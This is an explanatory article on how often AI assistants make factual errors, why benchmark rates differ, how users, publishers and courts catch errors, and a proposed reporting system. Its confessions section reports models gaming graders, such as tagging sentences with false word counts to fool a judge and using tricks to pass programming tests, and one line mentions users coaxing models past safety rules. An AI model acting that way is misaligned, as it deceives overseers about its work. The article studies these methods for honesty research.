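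Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

The results for health are also poor. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) entered 3,611 health questions into Google in September 2026 and had an AI model, GPT-4.1, grade Google's AI overviews against criteria that doctors had written for each question. When the doctors had listed a specific inaccurate or harmful claim that an answer should avoid, 22.2% of the overviews made such a claim.

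### Why the rates can't be compared

| Test | Questions | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC, 2025 | News | Journalists | 20% had accuracy problems, 45% had any significant issue |
| Stanford HAI, February 2026 | Multiple choice on the day's BBC news | Comparison with the BBC's answer | 12% wrong |
| Oumi, February 2026 | Fixed facts that had misled older models | AI model | 9% wrong |
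| Forum AI, published May 2026 | Elections | Forum AI | 36% had a factual error, 90% failed on accuracy, bias or sources |
| NPR, July 2026 | State propaganda | Journalists with fact-checks | 7% failed completely, about 25% did not debunk the story |
| Agnoli and colleagues, September 2026 | Health | AI model with doctors' criteria | 22% made a claim the doctors had warned against, where they had listed one |

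The choice of questions alone can produce larger differences than those in this table, so the table does not show that news answers improved from 20% wrong in 2025 to 12% in February and then deteriorated to 36%. When the Stanford researchers changed one detail in some of their questions so that each rested on a false premise, the scores of four leading chatbots fell from between 88% and 96% to between 19% and 70%. Asking open-ended questions instead of multiple-choice ones lowered accuracy by 16 to 17 points.

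Testers often choose difficult questions. For example, BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes a study in which researchers asked five chatbots about areas of health already prone to misinformation. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary users get a wrong answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant is wrong on 30% of difficult questions and 2% of ordinary ones, and that 5% of the questions people ask are difficult. Its overall error rate is 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 2% = 3.4%, but a test made up only of difficult questions would give 30%.

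Reported error rates also depend on which faults graders count. In the EBU and BBC audit, 20% of answers had accuracy problems, 45% had significant issues and 81% had problems of some kind.

Some studies check whether the cited pages support an AI answer, not whether the answer is true. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) split the overviews for trending searches into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11% of them. Agnoli and colleagues estimated that the cited pages failed to support about 43% of the cited statements in health overviews. An unsupported claim can still be correct, and in the health study an overview's accuracy had no relation to how well its sources supported it.

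Finally, the systems change quickly. Google's overviews scored six points higher in Oumi's test in February than in October. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions that Bing's summaries had failed, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. Even an improvement, such as answering more questions, can increase errors. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the share of responses containing false information in NewsGuard's own tests rose from 18% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. In 2024 most chatbots had avoided making false claims on many questions about news and politics by declining to answer them.

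### Developers' own figures

Developers have access to users' conversations, so they can test their models on the kinds of questions people ask. OpenAI did something close to this for GPT-5.2, using prompts designed to mirror real ChatGPT conversations and an AI grader with web access. Aigazine reports that 0.8% of claims made by the model's "Thinking" version were incorrect and that 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error.

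The second figure is higher because a response contains many claims. If each claim has a 0.8% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that a response with *n* claims contains at least one error is

$$1 - 0.992^n$$

This is about 6% for seven claims and 15% for twenty. If a model's answers get longer, its individual claims can therefore become more accurate without many more of its answers being free of errors. That seems to have happened with GPT-5.5. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often because it made more claims per response.

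OpenAI measured that improvement on real conversations in which users had flagged an error, so the result can't show whether the model also improved on errors that nobody noticed. The GPT-5.2 figures are more representative, but OpenAI has since replaced that model several times.

### From a rate to a number of errors

According to Ortiz, *The New York Times* multiplied Oumi's error rate by Google's five trillion searches a year to get tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. That estimate is too high, because most searches don't produce an overview. Xu and colleagues saw one for 13.7% of the 55,393 trending queries they tried. At that rate, Google would show about 78 million overviews an hour, and a 9% error rate would make about 7 million of them wrong.

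Both percentages are doubtful, because trending queries are not typical searches and Oumi's questions were harder than usual. Even if only 1% of overviews were wrong, there would be nearly 800,000 errors an hour. By comparison, the AI Incident Database adds about two entries a day.

Even if AI assistants make many errors, people wouldn't necessarily be better informed without them. NPR found that search results also contain falsehoods, and *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* found similar gains from both. Someone who gets 50 correct answers and one wrong one may well have learned more than someone who never asked.

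### How often people check

Surveys suggest that people check chatbot answers irregularly. In a survey by F-Secure (2026), a company that sells security products, 89.5% of people accepted full or partial responsibility for verifying what a chatbot told them, but 70.1% said they checked only sometimes, rarely or never. The true figure could be higher than 70.1%, because people may overstate how often they check.

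Behaviour on Google is consistent with this. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%. Some of those clicks would not have been to check the overview, but a user who opens no page can't compare it with its sources.

About half of American adults who get news from chatbots say they have seen information there that they believed was inaccurate, and about a third find it hard to tell what is true, according to Stanford HAI. YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding* found that one in nine of those who use AI this way every day say they have never encountered a hallucination, which is something a model makes up.

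Most of the people in the survey who said they had never encountered a hallucination probably have. Someone who asks one factual question a day and gets a wrong answer 1% of the time has a 97% chance of receiving at least one within a year. Some respondents may have started using AI assistants recently, or may not count a wrong date as a hallucination, but the rest have probably believed a wrong answer.

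Surveys can't measure what share of errors people catch, because nobody can report an error they missed. Measuring it would take an experiment that gives people answers with known errors and counts how many they find. The closest evidence is an experiment on people's willingness to check, which Ortiz describes, by Maarten Sap's team at Carnegie Mellon University. Participants saw a trivia question and the opening words of a reply, but not the answer, so they could judge the reply only by its wording. Nearly 90% trusted the reply when the wording expressed certainty, and about 90% chose to look up the answer themselves when it expressed doubt.

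Trust in AI may reinforce itself. TechRound reports that in a survey by the consumer group Which?, nearly half of people who search with AI said they trusted the results to a great or reasonable extent, rising to 65% among frequent users. YouGov found that people who often encounter hallucinations trust chatbots less. Noticing errors may reduce trust, or people who distrust chatbots may check more and so find more errors.

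### What makes an error hard to see

People usually ask an AI assistant a question because they don't know the answer, so they may not notice when the assistant gets it wrong. A historian who would spot a wrong treaty date has little reason to ask an assistant for the date. A hospital nurse who might notice a wrong dose, by contrast, has been trained to recognize the correct one.

Spelling mistakes or a strange layout can warn readers that a website is careless, but an AI assistant's false statements are as well written as its true ones. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, cites work suggesting that people judge AI by its fluency, tone and apparent authority, but says that researchers still need to test whether these make its errors more persuasive.

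Citations can reassure users without helping them spot errors. One question in the Stanford test asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC Hindi article said 7%. The chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12% and answered 10%. A user who opened that source would have found a figure that agreed with the answer. In the health study, overviews also lacked citations more often when the question was riskier, with none in 17.6% of those for high-risk questions and 6.4% of those for low-risk ones.

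The consequences of a wrong answer may come too late for anyone to connect them with it, or may never reveal the error. Copilot wrongly told Which?'s testers that passengers always get a full refund when a flight is cancelled. A traveller who believed this might discover the error only months later, at an airline's desk. In another case from Agnoli and colleagues, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, which was not in any of the cited pages. If the child is well the next morning, the parent has no reason to doubt the advice and may pass it on.

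Sometimes the error harms someone other than the user. An office worker who pastes a wrong figure into a report may never hear from the client who relied on it. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) cites a March 2026 paper on service workers, which found that they didn't check AI output mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

Even people who write about AI miss errors. According to Axios, *The New York Times* found several invented or misattributed quotations in a book on how AI affects truth, and a reporter who covered AI lost his job after publishing quotations that an AI tool had made up. These errors came to light because many people read the published text, whereas most answers from an AI assistant have only one reader.

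### Which errors people are likely to notice

The table below ranks seven kinds of factual error by how likely people are to notice them, from most to least likely. The order is based on reasoning, and the last column gives the little evidence that bears on it.

| Kind of error | How someone would notice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction that fails at once, such as a menu option that doesn't exist | The user tries it | None, reasoning only |
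| A statement that contradicts common knowledge, such as the wrong pope | The user already knows better | None, reasoning only |
| An invented source | The user opens the link or searches for the title | Indirect: people click less when an overview appears |
| An altered or invented quotation | Someone finds the original, or the person quoted objects | A few cases in which professional writers missed one |
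| An outdated rule, or one from the wrong country | An office or company refuses a request, perhaps months later | None, reasoning only |
| A slightly wrong figure in an otherwise correct answer | Someone happens to know the figure or looks it up | None, reasoning only |
| A false answer that confirms what the user already believed | Someone else corrects the user | Indirect: chatbots often accept false premises, but no figures on users |

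The middle of the ranking is the least certain. A lawyer who must file every source with a court may find an invented source within a day, while someone settling an argument may never open the link. An outdated rule could also rank higher where money is at stake. Shao mentions that Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer about bereavement fares, which led to legal proceedings.

The ranking also has little to do with how much harm an error does. A menu option that doesn't exist wastes a minute, but a wrong dose of a medicine could be fatal, even if it is only a slightly wrong figure in an otherwise correct answer.

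## What users, outsiders and the models themselves report

A user who notices that an AI assistant's answer is wrong can report it most easily by pressing the thumbs-down button underneath. This takes a second, compared with half an hour for an aviation report, and nobody punishes the user for doing it. These buttons still don't capture most errors, so ease and safety aren't the only things that affect reporting.

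Few users press the rating buttons. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) puts the share of interactions that receive a rating at 0.5% to 5%, but takes that range from an earlier document that Morandi co-wrote. The people who do respond are mostly either delighted or, far more often, annoyed. A thumbs-down also doesn't show what annoyed them, which may have been a false answer, an overly long one or a refusal to help.

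### Why a perfect correction still misses errors

To illustrate the effect of this selection, suppose an assistant gives a million answers, of which 90% are good. Users rate 0.2% of the good answers and 2% of the bad ones, and we assume for now that every rating is correct.

| | Answers | Share rated | Thumbs up | Thumbs down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 900,000 | 0.2% | 1,800 | 0 |
| Bad | 100,000 | 2% | 0 | 2,000 |

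Of the 3,800 ratings, 1,800 are positive, so the share of good answers appears to be 47%. The company can correct the bias if it knows the response rates for good and bad answers. It divides 1,800 by 0.2% to get 900,000 good answers and 2,000 by 2% to get 100,000 bad ones, so the true share is 90%.

But users can't object to an error they haven't noticed. Suppose that half of the bad answers look fine to the people who receive them, who therefore rate them just as they rate good answers:

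| | Answers | Share rated | Thumbs up | Thumbs down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 900,000 | 0.2% | 1,800 | 0 |
| Bad, and the user notices | 50,000 | 2% | 0 | 1,000 |
| Bad, but the user doesn't notice | 50,000 | 0.2% | 100 | 0 |

Now there are 1,900 positive ratings and 1,000 negative ones. The same correction gives 950,000 good answers and 50,000 bad ones, or 95% quality. The company has corrected perfectly for who responds, and its estimate of the error rate is still half the true one. The 95% is the share of answers that users were satisfied with. In general, if a share *b* of answers is bad and users notice a share *d* of those, the corrected estimate is

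$$1 - b \times d$$

With 10% of answers bad and users noticing only a tenth of them, the estimate would be 99%.

The uncorrected score has also risen, from 47% to 66%, although the assistant is only as accurate as before. A company that judged its models by ratings could therefore conclude that they were making fewer errors when the errors had only become more convincing.

### Grouping and reweighting

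Morandi and Viswanathan, of the technology company Cisco, propose estimating the quality of a system's answers from its ratings, without checking each answer. Software first groups users' questions by topic. It turns each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then clusters questions whose numbers are close together.

The next step corrects for users rating some topics more often than others. For example, a service might get 90% of its questions about cooking and 10% about tax. If 90% of the cooking answers and 50% of the tax answers are good, overall quality is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86%. But if people rate tax answers nine times as often as cooking answers, each topic supplies half of the ratings and the average is 70%. The company knows how many questions it received on each topic, so it can weight the two scores by those shares to recover the 86%. For topics with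 very few ratings, the method moves the estimate towards the average of the other topics, so that a few low ratings don't determine a topic's score.

Reweighting by topic fails if unhappy users are more likely than happy ones to rate answers on the *same* topic. For each topic, the company sees only the number of thumbs up and thumbs down, which isn't enough to work out three unknowns: the share of good answers, the chance that a user rates a good one, and the chance that a user rates a bad one. The 1,800 positive and 2,000 negative ratings in the first example could come from an assistant that is right 90% of the time, or from one that is right half the time and whose users rate 0.36% of good answers and 0.4% of bad ones.

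What settles the matter is the ratio between the two response rates. If users are *k* times as likely to rate a bad answer as a good one, and there are *U* thumbs up and *D* thumbs down, then quality is

$$q = \frac{kU}{kU + D}$$

| Assumed ratio *k* | Estimated quality from 1,800 up and 2,000 down |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47% |
| 2.5 | 69% |
| 5 | 82% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 95% |

The ratings can't show which row is right, so Morandi and Viswanathan add a prior, a range of plausible values that the analyst supplies in advance. Their default prior assumes that users rate about 7% of good answers and are about 2.5 times as likely to rate a bad one, with a fairly wide margin around both figures.

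### How well the method did

The method was tested on 20,000 answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 had already scored every answer from 1 to 10. Answers that scored 7 or more counted as good, which made 62.5% of them good. The test then simulated users who rated a biased selection of the answers. About 49% of the answers fitted no topic and were dropped.

In the main test, the simulated users were up to ten times as likely to rate a bad answer as a good one. The raw ratings averaged 26%. Correcting for each topic's response rate raised the estimate only to 38%, because the correction ignored the difference in how often happy and unhappy users left ratings. With the prior, the estimate was 55%, about eight points too low, with a range of 38% to 72%.

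Depending on the strength of the bias, the method with the prior was off by 4 to 13 points, and the raw average by 2.5 to 43. (The abstract gives 25 as the lower figure for the raw average, but the detailed results give 2.5.) The raw average did best when happy and unhappy users were equally likely to respond. In that case, the method with the prior made the estimate worse because it corrected for a bias that wasn't there.

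In 50 further simulations, the method's range contained the true figure every time, but the range was typically about 40 percentage points wide. That is too wide for a company to tell whether a new model had halved the share of bad answers from 10% to 5%.

The test also favoured the method, because the simulated users rated an average of 7% of good answers (between 2% and 12%, depending on the topic), and the prior was centred on 7%. A real company would have to find its own figures. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest estimating them from the counts of thumbs up and thumbs down, by assuming that about half of all answers are good. In the first example above, this gives a ratio of 1.1, and the formula then gives a quality of 50%, the same as the starting assumption. They reply that the prior is loose enough to absorb a wrong guess if true quality is between 30% and 70%, a range they consider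 wider than is reasonable for a commercial product.

Yet the one real deployment they cite falls outside that range. Based on its ratings, 34% of answers were good, against a "recovered true quality" of 83%. These figures come from the earlier document, a defensive publication (a description of an invention that stops others from patenting it) by Morandi and another colleague. The word "recovered" suggests that the 83% is itself a corrected estimate, and they leave it to future work to confirm the result on a deployment with checked answers. The 49-point gap is a plausible example of how far ratings can mislead, but it is not a measurement of AI assistants in general.

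For factual errors, it matters more that the simulation treated every rating as correct, so a user who rated a bad answer always gave it a thumbs-down. The simulation therefore matches the first table above and leaves out the errors in the second table that users don't notice. No prior about response rates would account for those errors. A company could have people check a random sample of conversations, as OpenAI says developers can do, but then it could estimate the error rate directly from that sample.

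### Corrections typed in conversation

Many people who would never press a feedback button will type "no, that's wrong". In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) read 109 conversations between people and AI systems and marked every later message in which the user responded to the quality of the previous answer. In a random sample of 34 conversations from the WildChat collection, 30 of the second messages contained such feedback. The rate was lower in the LMSYS collection (43 of 74), even though those conversations came from an earlier study that had selected examples of feedback. In both collections, nearly all messages from the fifth onwards contained feedback.

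These shares are far higher than the 0.5% to 5% who press a button, but they include more than error reports. Liu and colleagues count four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake, pointing it out and correcting it, and asking for something that was missing. A user who asks for a label on a chart's vertical axis is giving feedback but isn't reporting an error. The sample also leaves out anyone who asked one question and left, as a person who believes a wrong answer is likely to do.

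Users rarely praised models, and their praise was a poor guide to quality. In LMSYS, many of the requests that led to praise were attempts to get a model to break its safety rules, and users praised the model to encourage it to continue.

This feedback is also hard to collect automatically. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to find the feedback in conversations they had marked by hand. It found 36% of the feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback. They then tried to improve a model by having a stronger system rewrite the answers users had complained about. Training on the rewrites helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

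Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that user feedback is more useful than such results suggest, because the AI models that grade the improvements miss some of them. They took good answers and had a model insert an error into each, for example by naming the wrong software library or deleting an essential step. The same model and a smaller one then tried to improve the damaged answers, with and without a comment from a simulated user. The larger model fixed 86% of the errors without a comment and 96% with one, while the smaller model fixed 43% and 78%.

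When only the version written with the comment had fixed the error, an AI judge should have preferred that version every time. It did so in 55% of cases for the larger model's answers and 81% for the smaller model's. On real conversations the figures were lower, at 34% and 54%, but the method used there to decide whether an answer had been fixed agreed only weakly with human checkers.

A user who spots a mistake can therefore supply information that an automatic check lacks, so companies have good reason to read what users type. But the simulated comments in the experiment came from the model that had inserted the errors, so they were based on exact information about what was wrong. In real conversations, a model rated only 48% of the feedback as applicable to everyone asking the same question. Much of the rest was personal, as when a user asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should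 be vegan.

### App reviews and flagged conversations

Some users complain in public instead. In *My AI is Lying to Me*, Massenon, Gambo and colleagues collected three million reviews of 90 AI apps from 2022 to 2024. They kept the roughly 350,000 that contained words about AI, then narrowed those to about 20,000 by searching for phrases such as "made up" or "makes no sense". Two researchers read 1,000 of these. Factual mistakes made up 38% of the problems users reported, nonsensical or irrelevant output 25%, and invented information 15%.

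Massenon and colleagues estimate that 1.75% of the reviews already flagged as relevant to AI errors report a hallucination. This is not the apps' error rate, or the share of all reviews that mention an error. They describe the 1,000 reviews both as a random sample from each type of app and as the ones that software ranked most relevant. Choosing reviews the second way would exaggerate how common such reports are.

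The examples they give are more informative than the percentage. One reviewer's travel guide said that Paris was the capital of England, another's assistant put the same event on Saturday and then on Tuesday, and a third user's avatar had three hands. Users could notice all three errors without looking anything up. If a travel app gives a museum's old opening hours, probably only a user who finds the museum closed and remembers where the hours came from will leave a bad review.

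Companies can still learn from complaints if they treat them as examples instead of counting them. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) reports that the new default model for ChatGPT made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on especially difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. The flagged conversations thus became a test for later models.

Such a test can overstate how much a new model has improved. Suppose an assistant gets a question wrong three times in ten. A user flags one of the wrong answers, and the company puts the conversation in its test set. If the same assistant tries again, it will probably get the question right, although nothing about it has changed. The company should therefore run the old model again on the same conversations before crediting the new one with an improvement, and OpenAI doesn't say in its announcement whether it did. Like OpenAI's test of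 GPT-5.5, this test also covers only errors that somebody noticed. In the same announcement, OpenAI reports 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on questions about subjects such as medicine, law and finance, a result that presumably doesn't depend on what users flagged.

### People and publishers named in the answer

The person a false statement is about is often best able to recognise that it is false, but may never see it. For example, an assistant might wrongly tell a landlord that a prospective tenant is bankrupt. The tenant would know at once that this was untrue and would have a strong reason to complain, but the landlord may choose someone else without the tenant ever seeing the answer.

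Data protection requests are one route for complaints of this kind. In 2024, OpenAI received 76,626 requests from users worldwide to correct personal data and completed 75,560 of them at least in part, according to its *California privacy rights reporting* (2026). The report doesn't give the number that concerned false statements in ChatGPT's answers, and many may have been about account details such as a misspelt name.

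Similarly, a publisher can recognise an invented quotation attributed to one of its articles, but it doesn't see the private conversation in which the quotation appears. The broadcasters that audited AI assistants in 2025 avoided this problem by asking the questions themselves, and NPR found the false attribution to *Le Point* the same way in its test.

### Invented cases in court

A court filing is different because it puts an AI assistant's output in front of a judge and opposing lawyers. The lawyers know the subject, have a list of every source, and can gain an advantage by finding a false one.

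In the best-known early example, a New York judge fined two lawyers in 2023 for a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began collecting such cases in April 2025 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 decisions worldwide by the end of that year. By 23 November 2026, the total was 2,334.

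According to Charlotin, the database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on material an AI system had made up, plus a few in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. It isn't meant to cover every fake citation. If a lawyer quietly withdraws a brief, or the parties settle before the judge writes anything, there is no decision to record.

In almost every entry, someone asked an AI system for help and filed what it produced without noticing the error, despite the risk of a fine or public embarrassment. Most of these people were not lawyers. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in October 2026, of which 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally classes 64 of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents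 as involving people without a lawyer and 18 as involving lawyers or their firms.

Lee warns that these figures don't show which group makes more mistakes. Working that out would require the number of filings each group prepared with AI, which nobody knows. Lawyers can also check citations in a professional database before filing, so they may catch some of their errors before anyone else sees them.

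Opposing lawyers don't always catch bad citations, even though they have a reason to look for them. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes an appeal in which judges preparing for the hearing found at least three cases that appeared not to exist and ten more that the brief misrepresented. The opposing lawyer hadn't mentioned any of them, and one of the judges asked why.

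A false description of a real case is harder to catch than an invented case, because the reader has to open the decision and understand it. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute over legal fees in which the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained made-up quotations and legal claims. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted the next day to revising the brief with AI without checking the citations, and filed a corrected version. The correction removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases, so the defendants had to write to the court again.

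An opposing party has good reason to expose an invented case that helps its rival, but little reason to point out that its rival has missed a better argument. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that AI's legal mistakes include arguments that quietly hurt the client. Those errors probably stay out of the database almost entirely.

### A falling count and a tiny rate

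Charlotin's count of cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By 23 November he had found 117 for the fourth quarter, which at the same pace would reach about 200 by the end of December. He credits the decline mainly to better AI models and tools, and told Robert that there aren't that many cases, "all things considered".

Part of the decline may come from a delay in finding cases. The four figures add up to 1,390, which with the 712 known at the end of 2025 makes 2,102, over 200 fewer than the database contained. The rest are presumably older decisions that Charlotin found later, and the counts for the most recent quarters will probably grow in the same way. A shift from invented cases to subtler errors would also lower the count, because courts catch fewer subtle errors. But the models have improved on other tests, and lawyers have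 had three years of warnings, so a real fall in invented cases would not be surprising.

LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* reports one documented hallucination for every 41,000 cases filed since the start of 2023, or about 0.002%. It cautions that the count includes only hallucinations that someone caught, and that the comparison includes filings prepared without AI. The 0.002% is therefore a minimum rate for court cases in general and gives little idea of the risk in a filing drafted with AI.

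The database is also a weak guide to which products fail. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found that 321 listed the AI tool as "Implied" and 145 as "Unidentified". Courts care whether the citation was real, and the lawyers have no particular reason to name the software.

Punishment seems to encourage concealment here, much as it does in hospitals. A Colorado lawyer discovered the invented cases before the hearing, didn't tell the court, and falsely blamed an intern. The lawyer was suspended for a year and a day and had to serve 90 days of it. Courts have begun to offer lighter penalties for honesty. When a federal appeals court fined another lawyer $2,500 in February 2026, it wrote that it would probably have imposed "lesser sanctions" if she had been more forthcoming. Because honesty only reduces the penalty, a lawyer who thinks nobody will check may still prefer to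 say nothing.

### Confessions

Only the model is present in every conversation. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) describes a method for training a model to report its own failures in a "confession", a second output that the model produces after its answer when instructed to. The confession lists everything the answer was supposed to do, assesses whether the answer did each of these things, and notes any doubts or difficult judgements.

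Training scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score is called a reward. OpenAI scored the answer as usual, for qualities such as correctness, style and helpfulness. A separate AI judge scored the confession only for honesty, and that score did not affect the answer's score. If the model cheated on a test and disclosed it in the confession, the answer kept any reward it had gained by cheating, and the confession received a reward too.

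This makes confessions a form of non-punitive reporting, with more generous terms than aviation offers. A pilot who reports a mistake may escape a fine but gains nothing else, and gets no protection for breaking a rule deliberately. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the method to an "anonymous tip line" that pays people for turning themselves in and lets them keep the loot. The method scores the answer and the confession separately for much the same reason that aviation protects pilots who report mistakes. If an honest admission lowered the reward for the answer, training would favour confessions that hid the problem. The comparison is limited because a pilot keeps quiet out of fear, while training makes whatever scored well more common.

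Barak and colleagues argue that a model is unlikely to learn to cheat in the confession too, because an accurate confession is usually the easier way to earn the reward. On a very hard programming task, a genuine attempt might have a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick a 50% chance, so training will favour the trick. But once the model has used the trick, describing it is simple, and checking the description is much easier than searching the whole program for faults. If the judge accepts a false denial half the time and an accurate confession more often than that, training will favour the accurate confession.

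One of OpenAI's experiments tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever the real length, and the judge often accepted this. As training went on, the answers fooled the judge more and more. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

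### What the confessions leave out

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to make it cheat, break instructions, invent facts or fail in other ways. On average, the model failed to comply and then didn't confess in 4.4% of cases. That figure is a share of all answers, including the good ones, so the share of failures that went unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of its answers, and 22% if it misbehaved in a fifth of them.

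Barak and colleagues later compared the model's confessions before and after training. When the model had behaved well, its confessions were mostly accurate even before training. When it had behaved badly, its confessions before training were more likely to express uncertainty about whether anything had gone wrong, while those after training more often listed the behaviour as a failure. On one test that gave the model a reason to answer badly on purpose, its confessions seemed worse after training. Most of the confessions that the judge marked as misses on that test admitted to wrong answers but left out the motive.

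OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, and the argument behind it may not hold for every model because it depends on lies being harder to produce than the truth. A confession that reports no problems is easy to write, and if the judge can't find the problem, it earns the same reward as an honest one. The promise to keep the two scores separate might also not last. If engineers used confessions to decide which answers to penalise in later training, the model might learn to confess less, just as pilots stopped trusting the FAA with their reports of near collisions.

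The main limit on confessions of factual errors is that a model can report only the errors it recognises. Almost all of the missed failures in OpenAI's tests happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not detect its mistake. Confessions therefore capture deliberate cheating better than honest mistakes, which is the reverse of the usual problem with self-reporting, where people hide the worst things they have done.

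Confessions should still reveal some factual errors. If a model invents a source because it couldn't find a real one, its confession may list the source as uncertain. A company could also request a confession after every answer instead of waiting for the few that users rate. But a model that learned the wrong year for a treaty from its training data can't report the error, because it takes the year to be correct. An experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues also suggests that models are worse at recognizing errors they can't fix unaided. When a model had to choose between a corrected answer and one that still contained an error, it chose correctly 88% of the time if it could fix the error unaided, and 72% of the time if it had needed a user's comment to fix it.

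## How a reporting system for factual errors would work

People already catch factual errors by AI assistants. Users type corrections, publishers spot invented quotations, and judges can't find cited cases. But the AI company has the corrections and the court has the fake citations, and nobody combines these records to check whether the same assistant keeps making the same mistake.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting system for AI in general. People who use an AI system, or are affected by it, report particular experiences. An administrator combines the reports over time to learn how the AI system behaves, and acts when certain patterns appear. Dai and colleagues know of no public reporting system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. Many of the parts exist separately, though, and a system for factual errors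 could combine them.

The AI company, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body could run the reporting system. The company has the logs and can fix the fault, but it can also ignore what it learns. An outside body knows little beyond what people report to it, but it can go to the press or the courts. A sensible arrangement would have the company collect reports and fix errors while an outside body receives copies of the reports and checks the company's figures.

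### What goes into a report

In an invented case, a tenant asks an AI assistant how much notice she must give before moving out of her flat. The assistant says two months, which is the rule in a neighbouring country. In hers it is one month. She pays an extra month's rent and later learns the real rule from a friend. A useful record of the error would look like this:

| Field | Entry | Who supplies it |
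|---|---|---|
| Question | How much notice a tenant must give | Software |
| Answer | Two months | Software |
| Date and time | 3 November 2026, 19:42 | Software |
| Model version and access channel | The exact version, in the phone app | Software |
| Tools and sources used | Web search, one page from a foreign housing charity | Software |
| Country | The tenant's own | Software, if she agrees |
| Correct fact, with evidence | One month, with a link to the housing ministry's page | Reporter |
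| Consequence | An extra month's rent | Reporter |

Anyone who finds an error should be able to report it, including people and publishers named in an answer. The report should include the date of the answer and any sources the assistant cited. For example, an assistant might give a user the law of the wrong country. The date matters because the law may have changed since the answer was given. The sources help to identify the cause. If the assistant copied a foreign page, the fault probably lies in how it searches, and if it used no sources, the model itself may have confused the two countries.

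Existing forms are poorly suited to reporting factual errors. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases, whose forms had between seven and 53 fields. Developers told the researchers that to repair a flaw they need the model, its version, the access channel and the user's location, yet most forms have a field only for the model's name. Few ordinary users could supply the rest anyway, because an app may not display the exact version.

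A feedback button inside the assistant can automatically record the user's context and the model version, which Google's staff need to diagnose the model's behaviour. Google gives this as its reason for handling problems with content through the button instead of its bug bounty, which pays researchers for finding security flaws (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier*). The drawback is that only Google receives the report.

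Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a form that can send one report to several places. It has six required fields and up to 30 in all, and the reporter's answers to a few opening questions determine which ones appear. Reporters can download the finished report or send it to the developers, security agencies and databases they choose. Sending one report to several developers would help when their assistants repeat outdated information from the same web page. A demonstration version exists, and several organisations have agreed to receive reports, but nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reporting. The form covers AI flaws of every kind, and reporting a typical factual error requires a much shorter one.

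The best intake for factual errors would probably be a button that fills in the technical fields and lets the user send a copy to an outside body. The tenant would have to type two short entries. This is only an idea so far.

The tenant may not know everything on the day she reports. The template that Sidhu and colleagues propose for AI incidents allows for this by having reporters mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. It also distinguishes initial, follow-up and final reports, which share an identification number. She could report the wrong answer in November and add in January that her landlord had refused a refund.

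### Who needs protection

The tenant risks nothing by reporting, so promising not to punish her would make no difference. But a pharmacist who reports that he repeated an assistant's wrong dose to a customer has to admit that he didn't check it. He may also be the only person who knows both that the answer was wrong and that somebody acted on it.

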